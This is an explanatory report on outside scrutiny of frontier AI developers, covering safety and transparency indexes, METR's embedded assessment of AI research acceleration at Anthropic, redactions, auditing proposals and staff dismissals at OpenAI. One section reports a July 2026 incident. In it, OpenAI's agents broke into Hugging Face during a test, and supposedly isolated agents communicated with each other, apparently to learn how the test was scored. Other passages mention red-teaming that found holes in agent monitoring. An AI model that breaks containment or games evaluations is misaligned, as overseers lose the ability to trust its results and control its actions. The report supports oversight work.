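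Many of the criteria cover subjects that also appear in the EU code or California's law, including tests of dangerous abilities, outside testing, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. But no government text in the earlier sections requires a company to have a plan for controlling AI that is much more capable than people. The reviewers also criticised companies for seeking military contracts, and the institute wants OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their lobbying into line with their stated commitments. A company could follow every official text and still lose marks on these subjects.

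### Small margins and strong opinions

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had marked it one step higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. Google DeepMind is just as close to a C-.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one harsh reviewer decided such cases. It also let each reviewer decide how to weigh the evidence within an area.

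Several reviewers have strong public views. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a statement published with the results. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Stuart Russell signed the open letter demanding full enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Reviewers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably have graded existential safety differently.

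Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas, however, gives almost the same ranking. Only Z.ai and Alibaba, which were a hundredth of a point apart, swap places. The reviewers' opinions therefore affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank.

### Credit for documents

Experts can consider a company's conduct, which researchers answering yes-or-no questions about documents often can't. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticising the company.

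The grades still depend heavily on what companies write down. The institute credits Meta with two improvements, one of which is a more detailed safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no framework, yet each got a D- for frameworks, while Mistral got an F. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their country's regulations.

OpenAI ranked first of the nine developers for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. A reader who saw only that ranking would have taken it for the most careful tester. The review covered evidence only up to 3 June, and in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. The reviewers had noticed a related weakness, since the institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it became widespread.

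### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities publish a narrower index of how much companies disclose about their *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other products run. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores each company by how many of 100 indicators it satisfies.

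Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their main models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. This may have put those six at a disadvantage, because a company that writes its own report can add information it has never published. In the 2024 edition, the scoring process led developers to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, an effect that few other attempts to grade AI companies can show.

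The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, and the large frontier developers were mostly in the middle.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 45. Finding out how much of the remaining fall is real would require scoring the same companies in both years against the same indicators.

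IBM's result also shows that general openness has little to do with severe risks. IBM came first here, but it had published only a summary of its governance practices, not a full safety framework. A company can score well by fully describing a weak practice, and Birch, the hypothetical company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing, would score badly.

The indicators on training data, computing power and how people use the models go beyond most government guidance on what developers should tell the public. California doesn't require these details in a release report, and under the EU code much of the technical detail goes only to officials. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on such private disclosure, which can't create public trust by itself.

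### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside check of a developer so far took place at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's safety framework has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and outsiders can't measure that pace from published documents.

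METR called its access to Anthropic "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The team saw data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own estimates and forecasts. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

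METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence is a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on Anthropic's version of the scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks.

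A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as hiring more people. METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that messier work may not have accelerated as much.

### What the August report left out

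Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR also read a longer, private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

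The published sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it might be to its own threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could see the omission, and researchers scoring the document against a checklist would probably have given the company credit for disclosing its view at all.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about the early warning threshold, which they thought Anthropic might already have crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by November.

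METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it judged that the corresponding section of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the sample size and the questions, and cited its own research showing that people find it hard to judge such things accurately. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

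Neither disagreement obliged Anthropic to do anything. Days after the November review, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, but whether the review influenced that decision isn't public. The review of the August report also came almost three months after the report, and until then the public had only Anthropic's version.

### Who may publish what

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

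The terms of METR's work have varied considerably.

| Work by METR in 2026 | What a company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of several companies, February–March | Withdraw from the project, or remove any non-public information about itself | Companies removed some details, which METR mentioned only if it thought them highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misaligned models, October | Block publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
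| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| New arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October | Remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified |

The terms in the first row come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and those in the second come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Reviewers may soften their criticism when a company can block publication, even if the company never uses that power. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

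Anthropic gave up that power in the new arrangement. The information it can still remove includes customers' data, communications with lawyers and details of how it designs its models, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. These terms seem to restrict Anthropic much more than those for the November assessment, which began two months before the announcement. The next assessment will show whether METR can publish more as a result. That depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories, since much of the evidence about research speed could count as information about model design.

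### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated how the AI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and OpenAI published its own account. METR found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test rather than to steal the answers.

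This outside explanation is useful because the remedy depends on the agents' motive. If agents are trying to get the answers, a company can store them somewhere safer, but if they are trying to find out how to get a high score, the same problem could arise in almost any test. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion, but it has an obvious interest in how people explain its accident.

However, an investigation of one incident can't reveal others that the company hasn't mentioned. The undisclosed losses of control that California alleges in its lawsuit came to light because the state could issue a subpoena. METR had set out in July, according to its *Updates*, what access outside investigators would need after such incidents, but a developer can still refuse to grant it.

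### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell an evaluator. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

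The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can ask a researcher to work with an evaluator and still object to a particular message or document. Without seeing OpenAI's policies and the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or whether OpenAI used a vague one against them. OpenAI kept working with METR. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's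 system for monitoring its agents.

The dispute matters for any check done inside a developer, because evaluators learn a great deal from talking with staff. Employees who fear for their jobs will probably answer only the question they are asked. California's law is unlikely to reassure them, because its whistleblower protections don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

A company could prevent much of this uncertainty by writing down in advance what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This helps, but it would be more reassuring if the company also promised not to punish anyone for doing so in good faith.

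### Making inside access routine

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. Checking ten topics at each of six companies in the same depth would take more than 30 person-years. An industry of this size could afford that, but it would require a permanent arrangement instead of occasional invitations.

In September 2026, researchers at GovAI proposed *embedded assessment*, in which outside experts work inside a developer and can follow decisions as they happen. This is the closest proposal to what METR now does. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is limited because a bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings.

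*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors get deep access to non-public information, so they can verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would let readers tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. The White House agreement of September 2026 requires an external auditor but sets no such levels.

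*Internal audit* relies on employees who don't run the safety work and report to the board. They have permanent access and know where to find records, but they depend on the company for their salaries. Many of the frameworks SaferAI scored gave them no role.

The differences are easiest to see with Alder, the hypothetical company that gave its testers two days with an old model.

| Who checks | How they might discover the problem | Why the public might still not hear of it |
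|---|---|---|
| A reader of Alder's documents | Only if Alder mentions it | Alder leaves it out |
| An internal auditor | By comparing the test records with the framework | The auditor reports to the board |
| An outside auditor | By interviewing the testers and asking for their contract | The findings may be confidential |
| An embedded assessor | By hearing about it from engineers before the launch | Alder may remove the detail or end the arrangement |

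An embedded assessor has the best chance of finding the problem while Alder can still fix it, but may become friendly with the people under review. A separate team that visits once a year would be less likely to, so combining the two makes sense.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it used free AI tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it still controls METR's access, which gives it some influence over any outsider who hopes to be invited back.

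Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. A consultancy may hope to win other business from a company it evaluates, so readers would need to know its total earnings from that company.

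Donations avoid this problem, but they might not pay for regular checks of every developer, and donors have their own opinions. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a public body choosing the evaluator. Companies would then share the cost but couldn't seek out the most lenient evaluator.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

**Security.** METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing how to exploit them before Anthropic fixed them would have been reckless, but the case for withholding those details weakens once they are fixed. Evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they accessed no sensitive information. Keeping the evidence on the developer's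 own laptops reduces this risk.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping methods that were expensive to develop as trade secrets, and an outsider can check whether they apply that label honestly. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five removals connected with an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In the November assessment, by contrast, the missing material was central to the conclusions.

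A frank description of a near miss may help someone sue the developer. If companies expect every internal assessment to end up in court, their employees may stop writing down their doubts, which would also make internal checks less useful. But regulators and other developers often have the most to learn from the incidents most likely to create liability. Lawmakers could offer limited protection to companies that report incidents promptly, but not to those that conceal them.

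Anthropic said in November that it removed some material because publishing it could help rivals. This is partly a safety argument, because if AI is already making AI research dangerously fast, publishing the details could speed up other companies too. Mowshowitz wanted fewer removals but accepted them in exchange for getting the assessment at all. But the argument is much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding results. A rival could gain a great deal from learning which training technique worked, but little from learning that Anthropic privately thought its research might be going twice as fast.

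Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee that identified ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious, but it refused, saying that public disclosure could accelerate other developers. That concern doesn't explain why people who don't build AI models shouldn't see the evidence in confidence. On 4 December, Byrne (2026) replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company.
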